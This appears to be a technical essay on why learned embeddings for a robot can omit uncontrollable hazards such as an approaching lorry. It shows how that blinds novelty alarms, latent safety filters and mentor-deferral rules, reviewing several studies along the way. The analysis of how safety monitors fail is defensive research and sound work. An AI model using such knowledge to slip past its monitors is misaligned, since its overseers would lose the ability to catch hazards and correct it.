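In the catcher game, the fruit is always relevant and falls predictably. Pendharkar (2026) varied control, relevance and predictability separately in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*.

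The main test world produces 12-by-12-pixel pictures. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner has one of two values, on top of a background of regularly shifting wave patterns. The world has four versions. In two of them the agent's actions switch the patch, and in the other two it changes by itself. In one version of each pair, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the patch, while in the other the patch has no effect on the reward. Another setting is the probability that an uncontrollable patch keeps its value until the next step. At 1 the patch never changes, and at 0.5 each new value is a coin toss. The main results use 0.5, which makes the uncontrollable, relevant patch a case of the random lamp.

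Pendharkar trained identical encoders with six objectives, running each objective three times on 20,000 transitions with random actions. The first objective was to reconstruct the whole image. The second was self-prediction, which means predicting the next embedding from the current one, and the third added the action as an input. The fourth combined self-prediction with an inverse model meant to favour controllable features. The fifth was inverse dynamics, and the sixth was reward-grounded self-prediction, in which reward labels also shape the embedding. Pendharkar then tested whether a linear probe could read the patch from each embedding, counting a score of 0.75 or more as keeping the patch. Guessing scores 0.5.

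The table gives the average scores for the uncontrollable, relevant patch in the main world and in a second world that resembles a grid-based game.

| Training objective | Patch world | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the picture | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Self-prediction with actions | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Self-prediction favouring controllable features | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.52 | 0.60 |
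| Reward-grounded self-prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the patch world, the embeddings that lost the patch had not collapsed, since they still used the equivalent of about 40 independent directions. They held plenty of information about the background but almost none about the patch, which alone determined the reward. Reward-grounded training kept both relevant patches, including the one the agent could not control, and dropped both irrelevant ones, while training to reconstruct the image kept all four.

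Reward-grounded training succeeds in Pendharkar's worlds because the reward depends on the patch and the action at the same step, so predicting the reward requires the patch. This is consistent with Rakelly and colleagues' finding that predicting the immediate reward is not enough, because at the traffic light the reward for a choice appears only in the next state. In this respect, a lorry that is still ten metres away resembles the traffic light more than the patch.

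When Pendharkar increased the embedding size from 16 to 1,024 numbers, self-prediction's score for the patch rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, even though the largest embedding has about seven times as many numbers as the picture has pixels. Reward-grounded training scored 1.00 at sizes up to 512 and 0.91 at 1,024, a drop Pendharkar attributes to too little training. The sweep did not include inverse dynamics.

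Few reward labels were needed. The score was 0.72 with labels on 1% of the transitions, 0.77 with 2% (400 transitions), and 1.00 with 5%. The 2% result passes the threshold, but a probe at that level still misclassifies the patch nearly one time in four. The labels are also unusually informative here because random actions earn and miss the reward about equally often, whereas recordings of a working yard would contain very few collisions.

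Setting the patch by a coin toss at every step is also extreme. A lorry that is reversing now will almost certainly still be reversing a tenth of a second later. In a third test world, self-prediction recovered the patch perfectly when it never changed, but scored 0.61 when it was random. Self-prediction might therefore do better with lorries than the main results suggest. Predictability does not help inverse dynamics, because even a constant patch carries no information about a random action.

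Some of the scores are hard to interpret. The encoder that was supposed to favour controllable features averaged only 0.67 on the controllable patches, because it succeeded in one run out of three and stayed near chance in the others. For inverse dynamics, Pendharkar reports results on the controllable patches only with an informed behaviour policy, so there is no direct check that the version with random actions would have kept a patch it should keep. Pendharkar attributes the score of 0.60 in the gridworld to random actions happening to carry a little information about the patch in some runs. With 20,000 transitions, however, the typical chance correlation between the actions and the patch would be below 0.01. The encoder may instead have preserved some information about the patch without any incentive to do so.

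All the worlds are tiny and artificial, and Pendharkar claims only that this failure exists and has an identifiable cause. The study included no robots, standard benchmarks or large pretrained models. The 0.52 for inverse dynamics is more credible because it agrees with the proof and the catcher experiment. In all three cases, though, the missing feature affects the reward but not the agent's movements. A lorry that sometimes blocks the robot can change the robot's path, so a multi-step inverse model can benefit from recording the lorry.

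### Is it a bug?

Ivashkov and colleagues regard the loss of information unrelated to the training actions as an advantage of their world model. Pendharkar's worlds illustrate a good argument for this view. Under random actions, the pictures and actions are the same whether or not an uncontrollable patch is relevant, and only the rewards differ. A method that learns without rewards, as theirs does, therefore has to treat relevant and irrelevant patches alike, and a designer who expects clutter will prefer to drop both.

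Their appeal to psychology fits less well. They draw on the idea that perception exists for the sake of action, and cite James Gibson's theory that organisms perceive their surroundings as possibilities for action. They give grasping, walking, avoiding and manipulating as examples. An animal that avoids a predator has to perceive it, even though it does not control where the predator goes. An observer may need to see only the animal to work out which action it has just taken, but the animal needs to see the predator to decide what to do next.

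In reply, Pendharkar cites the score of 0.52 as evidence that adding inverse dynamics does not preserve uncontrollable features that matter for the task unless the behaviour policy responds to them.

The loss would affect their planner, which scores a plan only by how close its predicted end is to the goal. If the embedding leaves out the lorry, a path through the lorry and a path around it can get the same score, as long as both are predicted to end at the goal.

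Even if a probe found a perfect record of the lorry in the embedding, the robot might still drive into it. The planner of Byrd and colleagues ignores the part of the embedding that holds uncontrollable features. The forward model for the controllable part does not take those features as input either, so it cannot predict that a lorry will block the robot.

### Data from a careful driver

A hazard can help predict the driver's actions if the driver responds to it in the recordings. Pendharkar tested this by training inverse dynamics on data from a policy that explored 20% of the time and otherwise chose the best action. The score for the uncontrollable, relevant patch rose from 0.52 to 1.00, while the score for the uncontrollable, irrelevant patch stayed at 0.51. If the policy explored by choosing between two actions with equal probability, its action matched the patch 90% of the time. Encoding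 the patch then lowers the uncertainty about the action from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Pendharkar does not count this as a success for unsupervised learning, because the actions themselves supply the right answer.

Rakelly and colleagues had tried the same remedy in the catcher game, with data from an agent that played optimally, but agents that used the inverse-dynamics embedding still performed poorly.

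The two results are consistent because the inverse model has different evidence of the action in each. In Pendharkar's version with an uncontrollable patch, the action does not change the patch, so the best evidence is the value the policy was responding to. In the catcher game, two successive images show which way the paddle moved, so the inverse model can identify the action without the fruit's position, even though that position explains why the player made the move.

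Taken literally, the inverse objective here favours an embedding that omits the fruit. The objective, I(A; Z′ | Z), measures how much the second embedding adds to what the first reveals about the action. If the player is an expert and the first embedding encodes both the fruit and the paddle, it almost determines the next action, so the second can add little. An embedding of the paddle alone scores higher. The networks in these experiments instead minimise the inverse loss, which neither rewards nor penalises encoding the fruit when the action can already be inferred from the paddle.

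Encoding the lorry helps a single-step encoder predict a careful driver's commands only if the driver reacts to the lorry and the robot's movement leaves some doubt about the command, as when the wheels slip. If every command has a distinct and visible effect, the movement alone identifies the command, so encoding the lorry doesn't improve the prediction even when the driver is careful.

A multi-step inverse model has more uncertainty to resolve. Suppose a lorry stands in front of the robot half the time. When it is there, the driver reverses first; otherwise, the driver picks the first move at random. The second move is always random. If the robot is back where it started after two moves, it may have gone forward and then back, or back and then forward. Given only the robot's positions, the uncertainty about the first move is then 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the lorry was there lowers it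 to 0.5 bits. Encoding the lorry can therefore help even if the robot never hits anything, unlike in recordings where the only evidence comes from the runs the robot survived.

This remedy can preserve distractors as well as hazards. If the driver always parks the robot when the lunchtime advert comes on, the advert also helps to predict the command. Careful driving might also cause problems for the model of Byrd and colleagues. Its training penalises the uncontrollable part of the embedding for containing anything that predicts the action. If the driver waits for a lorry, the lorry predicts the action, so the penalty would push the lorry out of the only part of the embedding meant to represent it.

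Careful driving also does not help with a hazard the driver never noticed, or a forklift that first appears in the yard next year.

### Mario and the enemies

One early result seems to show that an agent with this kind of embedding can learn to avoid dangers it does not control. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward except the curiosity bonus. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that this happens because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game and soon finds nothing new there.

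An agent can learn this from the bonus even if the embedding doesn't record the enemies. The bonus is a squared error, so it is never negative, and an agent that survives longer has more chances to collect it. Burda and colleagues warn that the end-of-game signal can reveal a good deal about the true reward, which they say earlier work without rewards had neglected. In some Atari games, an agent can score highly when its only reward is one artificial point for each step it stays alive.

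They removed the signal from their own experiments, so death became just another transition that returned the agent to the start. Their agents still avoided dying, because the beginning of a game is familiar and predictable and returning there earns little bonus. An embedding that shows how far Mario has got could be enough to produce this effect, even if it doesn't show the enemy that killed him.

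The agent could also see the enemies without the embedding. In the system of Pathak and colleagues, the network that chose Mario's moves processed the pixels directly through its own layers. The inverse-dynamics embedding belonged to a separate module that only computed the bonus, as Ivashkov and colleagues also point out. Even if the embedding had dropped the enemies, the policy could therefore learn from many deaths that touching one sent Mario back to familiar parts of the game. In catcher, the agent saw only the embedding, and it played badly.

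The behaviour the policy learned from pixels was also fragile. Without further training, the average distance covered by Pathak and colleagues' agent fell from 711 on the first level to 32 on the second, which is set at night. It was 319 on the third level, which is in daylight like the first but has different enemies. A yard robot could likewise have a policy that receives the whole image and an embedding used only to compute the bonus. It would still have to learn about lorries from collisions, unless rewards or a careful driver taught it first. A novelty alarm that receives only the embedding lacks the policy's direct access to the image of the lorry.

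## How a missing feature silences a novelty alarm

A novelty alarm that reads only an embedding cannot respond to anything the embedding leaves out. Suppose the yard robot is standing by the loading bay. Picture x₀ shows the yard as usual, and picture x₁ shows the same yard with a lorry reversing towards the robot. The alarm misses the lorry in three steps:

1. The novelty score depends on the picture only through its embedding, so s(x) = S(φ(x)). The function S can be anything, and it may also use embeddings stored during training.
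2. The encoder gives both pictures the same embedding, φ(x₁) = φ(x₀).
3. Both pictures therefore get the same score, s(x₁) = s(x₀). If the usual yard scores below the alarm's threshold, so does the yard with the lorry, and the robot does not call its mentor.

The alarm may still go off while the lorry approaches, for example because the robot has entered an unfamiliar corner. But it would have gone off there without the lorry too, so it can't be used to tell whether a lorry is coming.

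Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove the same point about safety filters. A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, and switches to a backup such as braking if the action looks unsafe. A latent safety filter bases this check on a world model's embedding, such as the vector of 544 numbers used in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). If two states share an embedding, the filter has to make the same decision in both. When an action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the filter is therefore wrong in one of them, however good its classifier is. The proof also covers alarms that monitor the world model's prediction errors, since those errors are also computed from embeddings and actions.

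### Distances, Gaussian processes and ensembles

A nearest-neighbour score, one common kind of novelty score, measures the distance from the present embedding to the closest stored ones. Simple scores of this kind are among the best at spotting unfamiliar images, according to the review of earlier work in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026). If the encoder ignores the lorry, the closest stored embeddings come from pictures of the empty yard taken from the same spot, and the distance is zero.

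A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, and the variance grows with distance from the training data:

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − vᵀ(K + νI)⁻¹v.

Here k measures how similar two embeddings are, v lists the similarities between z and each stored embedding, K holds the similarities among the stored embeddings, I is the identity matrix and ν is the noise variance. With a single stored embedding, a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 with distance, and ν = 0.01, the variance is 1 far from the stored embedding and 0.01 at it. A picture of the lorry that maps to the stored embedding therefore scores 0.01, the same as a thoroughly familiar scene.

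An ensemble is a set of networks that start training from different random weights, and their disagreement serves as the novelty score. If they all take the same embedding as input, each one repeats the prediction it made for the empty yard, so the lorry doesn't change their disagreement, however many networks there are. Giving each network its own encoder would weaken the argument a little, because one encoder might keep some trace of the lorry, though training them all on the same inverse loss would do nothing to encourage this.

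### Feature collapse

Researchers who work on image classifiers call this problem feature collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as mapping distinct inputs to identical feature vectors. An encoder can lose one feature this way and still keep many others, as happened with Pendharkar's patch.

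Two groups proposed remedies in 2020. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues penalised a network during training if its output responded too little or too much to changes in the input. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues constrained the layers so that distances between embeddings would reflect distances between inputs. Either method would push the yard robot's encoder to register the lorry, but also every new advert on the screen.

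The closest parallel to the inverse loss comes from Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*. If a classifier learns to name diseases from pictures that are all X-rays, recording that a picture is an X-ray does not help it tell the diseases apart. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier keeps zero information about such features if it compresses its input as far as it can without losing anything it needs for the labels. Real networks compress less than that, but the effect is large. When classifiers trained on medical images had to identify handwritten digits as foreign, the false-positive rate was 53% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

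The same reasoning applies to the yard, with actions in place of diseases. In a yard where no lorry ever came, every training picture lacks a lorry, so that absence can't help identify which action the robot took.

Yang and colleagues also measured nearest-neighbour distances in the features of a network pretrained on varied images. The false-positive rate fell to 0.9% for pictures from a different domain, but it was 79.7% for unfamiliar classes from the same domain. A strange lorry in a familiar yard may be closer to the same-domain case, since most of the picture is unchanged.

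### The Never Give Up score

The exploration bonus of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, whose agent had to ignore the changing wall colours of the Disco Maze, lets us put numbers on the argument. They compare the present embedding z with its ten nearest neighbours zᵢ in memory:

r = 1 / (√(Σ K(z, zᵢ)) + c), with K(z, zᵢ) = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε).

Here d is the distance from z to the neighbour, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the tenth neighbour, and c and ε are both 0.001. K is 1 for an identical embedding and close to zero for a distant one, so the sum roughly counts how often the agent has been in this state. Their agent empties its memory at the start of every episode. An alarm would instead retain the memory built up during training, but it could use the same formula.

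Suppose the robot has stood at this spot at least ten times before. If the encoder leaves out the lorry, all ten neighbours are at distance zero. The sum is 10 and the score is 1/(3.162 + 0.001), or about 0.32, the same as without the lorry. If the encoder includes the lorry and this moves the embedding to the typical neighbour distance from all ten, each K is about 0.001. The sum is then about 0.01 and the score is about 9.9, or roughly 31 times as high.

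The agent multiplies this score by its random-network factor, which is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the network's error on the raw picture exceeds its average. The agent keeps the factor between 1 and 5, so however large the network's error on the lorry, the score can rise only from 0.32 to about 1.6. The robot scores 9.9 just by driving to a part of the yard that it has not visited before. With a threshold low enough to catch the lorry, the agent would also call the mentor on every ordinary excursion. Because the agent multiplies the two values, the raw picture can only amplify the embedding's score.

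The score of 9.9 depends on ε. The main text gives 0.001, but the tables of settings list 0.0001 for the Atari games and 0.01 for the maze, which would change the score to about 31 or 3.2. The 0.32 stays the same.

The full algorithm also discards small differences. With the Atari settings, it treats any shift smaller than about 9% of the typical neighbour distance as zero, so a faint trace of the lorry in the embedding would not affect the score.

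### When a new object disturbs the embedding

The weakest step in the argument is that the encoder gives both pictures the same embedding. Training encourages this only for things that appear in the training data, and even then an encoder can keep features that do not help predict the agent's action. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues checked this in the game Montezuma's Revenge. The room number does not help predict the action, yet a simple classifier could identify it from the embedding with an error of just over 20%, compared with 96% for guessing. The embedding might well keep some information about a new lorry in the same way.

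A feature's trace in the embedding also has to be large enough to affect the novelty measure. In the same game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open doors. When the researchers replaced the learned embedding with a hand-made list of facts that included the number of keys, the agent tried a different combination of keys and doors in each of three successive episodes. It did not do this with the learned embedding, presumably because the number of keys held changed the distances too little. The agent picks up the keys itself, so even some things it controls can register too weakly to count as new.

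A large shift in the embedding can also fail to trigger the alarm if it lands on another familiar embedding. The encoder might mistake the dark lorry for the wall of the bay and place the robot at metre 5 when it is at metre 2. Metre 5 is just as familiar, so the distance to the nearest neighbours is still zero. World models make similar mistakes. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a model predicted that the robot would teleport from danger to a safe state as soon as the situation became unfamiliar. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the robot carry on.

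An alarm could therefore catch some new hazards by luck, but nobody could predict which ones. A new poster on the wall might change the embedding more than the lorry does.

### A block that the embedding lost

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian came closest to a direct test with an experiment they ran alongside their proof. In a simulated U-shaped maze, a planner steers a ball towards a goal by choosing five pushes at a time. Each episode has one block, in a random place, that the ball cannot move. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two successive camera images that clearly show the block. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards.

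The encoder uses the training method from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026). It learns to predict the next embedding and to recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last embeddings. Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, exact recovery forces the encoder to keep everything the actions can change within that sequence. The theorem does not guarantee that the encoder keeps the block's position, because no action can change it.

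Mootz and colleagues then built 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block was in a different place, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The two embeddings in a pair differed by about 0.001% of the typical distance between different scenes. A classifier trained on these embeddings to recognise hazards refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it let the ball hit something in one scene of each of those 116 pairs.

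The usual summary figure would not have revealed the problem. Mootz and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to miss 2% of hazards, and on new data it missed 1.8% overall but 15.3% of those the block caused. A separate encoder trained on safety labels told the scenes apart in 86% of the pairs and missed only 2.9% of the block hazards, so the images did contain the information.

With the planner running, collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 3% even with the blind filter. A filter that refuses enough actions will prevent some collisions without detecting the block, and this one refused so many that, in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything before time ran out.

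The earlier calculation showed that a multi-step inverse model can gain from recording an obstacle that gets in the way. The block sometimes did get in the way in the training data, but the encoder still dropped it. The position and velocity readings may be part of the reason, since they left little for the images to add about the pushes. An encoder that had only the images might have kept more of the block. The test covers one maze and one training run of this encoder. It also differs from a test of a novelty alarm because the block was present throughout training and the alarm was a classifier trained on labelled hazards.

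### Alarms that come too late

An alarm could look at the whole history of embeddings and actions instead of the latest picture. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show when this helps, using a system with a visible coordinate x₁, which is the embedding, and a hidden one, x₂. With u for the control input, the rate of change of x₁ is

ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂.

If c is zero, the hidden coordinate never affects the visible one. It can grow without limit in one run and stay at zero in another while the embeddings and actions in the two runs are identical, so no calculation on the history can distinguish them. If c is not zero, the alarm can calculate the hidden coordinate as x₂ = (ẋ₁ − u)/c, where ẋ₁ − u is the part of the visible coordinate's velocity that doesn't come from the command. The smaller c is, the more this magnifies measurement errors. With c = 0.1, an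 error of 0.01 in the velocity becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.

Until a lorry reaches the robot, c is effectively zero. Once the lorry blocks or pushes the robot, the movement no longer fits the command, and the inverse model can expose the mismatch because the command is known. Suppose the robot drives forward and the lorry stops it. The unchanged position looks like waiting, so the inverse model gives "forward" a probability of only 0.01. The loss jumps from nearly zero to 6.6 bits, which is a clear signal. But if the lorry started ten metres away and reversed at half a metre a second, the loss was normal for the twenty seconds when a warning would have been useful. If the robot was waiting anyway, the loss stays normal until the lorry pushes it.

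Looking further ahead adds to the delay. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) points out that an alarm that compares predictions with what happens Δ steps later cannot respond sooner than Δ steps after the trouble begins, and that slow changes such as a drifting sensor may need a large Δ. An inverse model that compares pictures k steps apart has to wait k steps for the same reason. Noise also makes prediction errors harder to use. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), methods that relied only on errors in predicting a robot's state did well when noise was low, but their average precision, which measures how well they rank anomalies above normal behaviour, fell by an average of 44% when noise was high.

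Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found late recognition on a real robot arm tilting an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. From camera images, a simple probe could detect with 99% accuracy whether rice had already spilled. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only the camera put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. With a touch sensor on the finger as well, the probability was that low for only one such movement.

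In a second task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With a heat camera, the safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With an ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. The filter did intervene, at widely varying temperatures, so the alarm was not simply silent, but the backup behaviour it had learned usually left the pan where it was. In both tasks, the camera never recorded the missing quantity, so no encoder could have recovered it from a single image. In the maze, a better encoder could have represented the block.

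### A mentor who gets the wrong calls

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested novelty alarms that make an agent ask for help. In the video game CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. Whenever the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on the new levels chose its next move.

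Alarms based on how unsure the agent was about its next move mostly went off at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on the embedding inside the agent's network. It triggered requests for help throughout the level, but they found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the misplaced coin. Requesting help at random moments worked about as well. A detector that used the raw image did not solve the problem either, perhaps because the coin fills so few pixels.

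Trinh and colleagues trained two more alarms directly on the test levels to find out how well an alarm could do. The alarm that received the image triggered a request for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the embedding did so in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the embedding probably does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because an alarm that does well by detecting ledges would gain little from detecting coins.

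This embedding was learned from rewards, and the coin is a goal rather than a danger. But the cause is similar to the one in the yard. During training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent could succeed without representing the coin.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have exposed an agent to a new, uncontrollable hazard and measured the alarms from an inverse-dynamics embedding. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) describes novelty detection as relatively unexplored in reinforcement learning, and its method compares the agent's observations with a world model's predictions. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trains a separate network to reconstruct its input and uses the reconstruction error as the novelty score. Neither method tests the argument, because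 neither relies on an embedding that has to predict actions.

The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could record a simulated yard robot acting at random in a yard without lorries, then train three encoders on the pictures: one with a single-step inverse loss, one with a multi-step loss and one with an added forward loss. For comparison, they could train a fourth to redraw the pictures and leave a fifth untrained. Each encoder would feed the same nearest-neighbour alarm, set to go off on 2% of ordinary pictures.

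The test pictures would come in sets of three: the yard as usual, the same yard with an approaching lorry that has not touched anything, and the same yard with a harmless new poster as large as the lorry. If an encoder ignores the lorry, its alarm will go off for about 2% of the lorry pictures, the same as for ordinary ones. If new objects disturb the embedding, the rate will be higher, and the poster pictures will show whether the alarm responds to lorries in particular or to anything strange. Testing a second group of encoders, trained in a yard where lorries drove past without getting in the way, would show whether seeing harmless lorries teaches an encoder to ignore dangerous ones. The researchers should also record the time between the alarm and the collision, since an alarm at the moment of impact would count as a detection but leave the mentor no time to act.

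## When to defer on a danger the agent cannot influence

Someone could object to calling the mentor even if an alarm went off twenty seconds before the collision. The robot cannot stop the lorry, so the lorry may seem irrelevant, and an encoder that drops it may seem to lose nothing useful.

This objection confuses control over an event with control over exposure to it. The lorry harms the robot only if it reaches a spot while the robot is standing there:

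P(harm) = P(the lorry reaches the spot) × P(the robot is there when it does).

The robot cannot change the chance that the lorry comes, but it can drive three metres to one side, which may reduce the chance that it is in the lorry's path to zero. Similarly, sailors cannot stop a storm, but they can stay in harbour if they know it is coming.

### Who can do something about it

Whether the robot should call its mentor depends on who can act on the danger and who knows what to do.

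| Situation | Example in the yard | Is asking worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows the right response | A lorry reverses along its usual track, and the robot knows to move to the kerb | No, the robot can simply move |
| A response exists, but the robot does not know it | A lorry with a trailer swings wide, and the robot cannot tell which side is safe | Yes, if the mentor knows how trailers turn |
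| Only the mentor can act on the hazard | A lorry reverses towards a pedestrian, and the mentor can phone the driver | Yes |
| Nobody can act on the hazard | A crane has already dropped its load | No |

The objection holds for the falling load, but only because the mentor cannot do anything about it either. In the pedestrian example, the robot can influence neither the lorry nor the pedestrian in its path, which is a good reason to call somebody who can.

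### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance of harm if the robot carries on alone, L the loss if the harm happens, m the share of the harm that the mentor would prevent, and c the cost of asking. The robot should ask if

p × L × m > c.

An agent should defer to a mentor when its own expected loss exceeds the mentor's by more than the penalty for asking. If the danger harms an agent acting alone with probability p, the harm causes a loss L, and the mentor would cut the expected loss by a fraction m, then the expected loss is pL without the mentor and pL(1 − m) with the mentor. The agent should therefore ask when the saving, pLm, is larger than the penalty. Asking saves little if the agent already knows how to get out of the way, because p is close to zero, and it saves nothing if the mentor cannot help, because m is zero.

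Suppose p = 0.02, L = 1000, m = 0.9 and c = 5. Asking saves 18 and costs 5, so the robot asks. If the embedding hides the lorry, the robot still estimates p as 0.0001, the value for an empty yard. Asking then seems to save only 0.09, so the robot carries on. Changing the other numbers is a poor remedy, because the designers would have to set the loss above 55,000 or the cost below 0.09 to make the robot ask at p = 0.0001, and it would then also ask about every ordinary picture of the empty yard.

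The robot does not need to understand a hazard before it asks the mentor. Suppose it has noticed something strange and thinks there is a 50% chance that the mentor can prevent 90% of the harm and a 50% chance that the mentor can prevent none of it. Then m averages 0.45, and asking reduces the expected harm by 9, which is still enough to make asking worthwhile.

Delay reduces m because a late answer is useless. Suppose the mentor's answer takes between 5 and 25 seconds to arrive and take effect, with every time in that range equally likely. If the robot asks with 20 seconds left, the answer is in time with probability 0.75, and asking saves 13.5. With 10 seconds left and the same p, asking saves 4.5, slightly less than the penalty for asking. With 4 seconds left, it saves nothing, even if a collision is almost certain.

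*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, a 2025 paper, found that language-model agents became substantially safer, and hardly less helpful, when they had explicit permission to quit risky or ambiguous tasks. Quitting prevents harm when the agent's own next action would cause it, but a robot that quits in the loading bay is still in the lorry's path. Pausing is therefore a bad default for this kind of danger. If the robot knows a safer place to wait, it should go there first.

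The value of m might be learned from past interventions. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot on records of past interventions, including how helpful they had been. The robot requests help when it predicts that an intervention will help it prevent a failure or recover from one. In live missions with human supervisors, this reduced unnecessary alerts and made exploration more efficient. However, for a hazard that nobody has met before, there are no records of whether help was useful.

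### Agents that expect the worst

The rule needs an estimate of p, which is hard to make for a danger the agent has never seen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids estimating p directly. Its idealised agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%, and rates each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of them.

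Before acting, the agent checks whether to defer to the mentor. It defers if even its best plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better. To check the second condition, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and compares the value of the mentor's policy with its own worst-case value plus a random margin.

The check for zero also covers dangers that the agent cannot influence. A model might match the real world exactly, except that all rewards are zero from the moment a lorry first enters the yard. Until then, no observation counts against this model, so if β is high enough, it stays among the worlds the agent considers. Once the lorry enters, no action can undo its arrival, so every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the agent defers.

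Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(k·w),

an event of this kind never happens for the first time while the agent is choosing the action. Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world, and k is the initial probability of the zero-reward version divided by w. If k·w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, but a β of 0.99999 guarantees 99%. Applied to the lorry, the theorem doesn't keep it out of the yard, but it puts the mentor in control when the lorry first appears.

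The argument requires the agent's history to contain the lorry, so it fails if the agent receives only embeddings that omit the lorry. The protection is also brief, because the first positive reward the agent receives with the lorry in view refutes the zero-reward model. After that, the agent might not defer when the next lorry comes.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −B is possible, where B is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value is −1 or less. If it assigns probability q to receiving −B forever, that value is at most 1 − (B + 1)q. With B = 999, a q of 0.002 is enough to trigger the handover.

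The agent's suspicion rises when something simple happens for the first time. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts at the current moment. "Halt when a lorry first appears" is an equally short program whether or not the agent caused the lorry to appear. The agent hands over control after the event but before its next action, which is early enough if the event is the lorry's appearance but too late if it is the collision.

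"Halt when a new poster first appears" is also short, and the agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these safety handovers is finite however long the agent runs, but the limit is about 6.9 million when B = 999, the discount factor is 0.99 and the true world has an initial probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, so any working version would have to approximate it.

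### Asking when nothing similar has happened before

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a trigger much closer to an ordinary novelty alarm. The agent picks an action and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, receives the answer before acting, and follows it.

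Plaut and colleagues study an agent that tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If each step is 99.9% safe, an agent that takes a thousand steps avoids catastrophe only 37% of the time. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They can rule this out if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn and advice carries over between similar situations.

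They call this second condition local generalization. When the agent reuses advice from another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe may change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. An embedding that drops the lorry violates this condition because it makes the distance between the yard with the lorry and the yard without it zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so "drive forward", which was good advice in the empty yard, would have to be exactly as safe in the yard with the lorry as the mentor's advice for that yard, and it is less safe.

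The theorem requires only that some suitable embedding exists, but the agent has to measure its distances in that embedding. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of two spots on an X-ray, measuring 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, an encoding that recorded only size would wrongly treat the spots as similar, whereas a better one would place them far apart.

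Their paper extends the guarantee to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Both the average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate of asking approach zero. But the limit on the number of questions in T steps grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions in the description of the situation. Leaving out constant factors, this comes to about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one dimension, and about 530,000 for ten. Designers therefore have a good reason to want a small embedding. Dropping the advertising screen makes the guarantee cheaper, while dropping the lorry makes it invalid.

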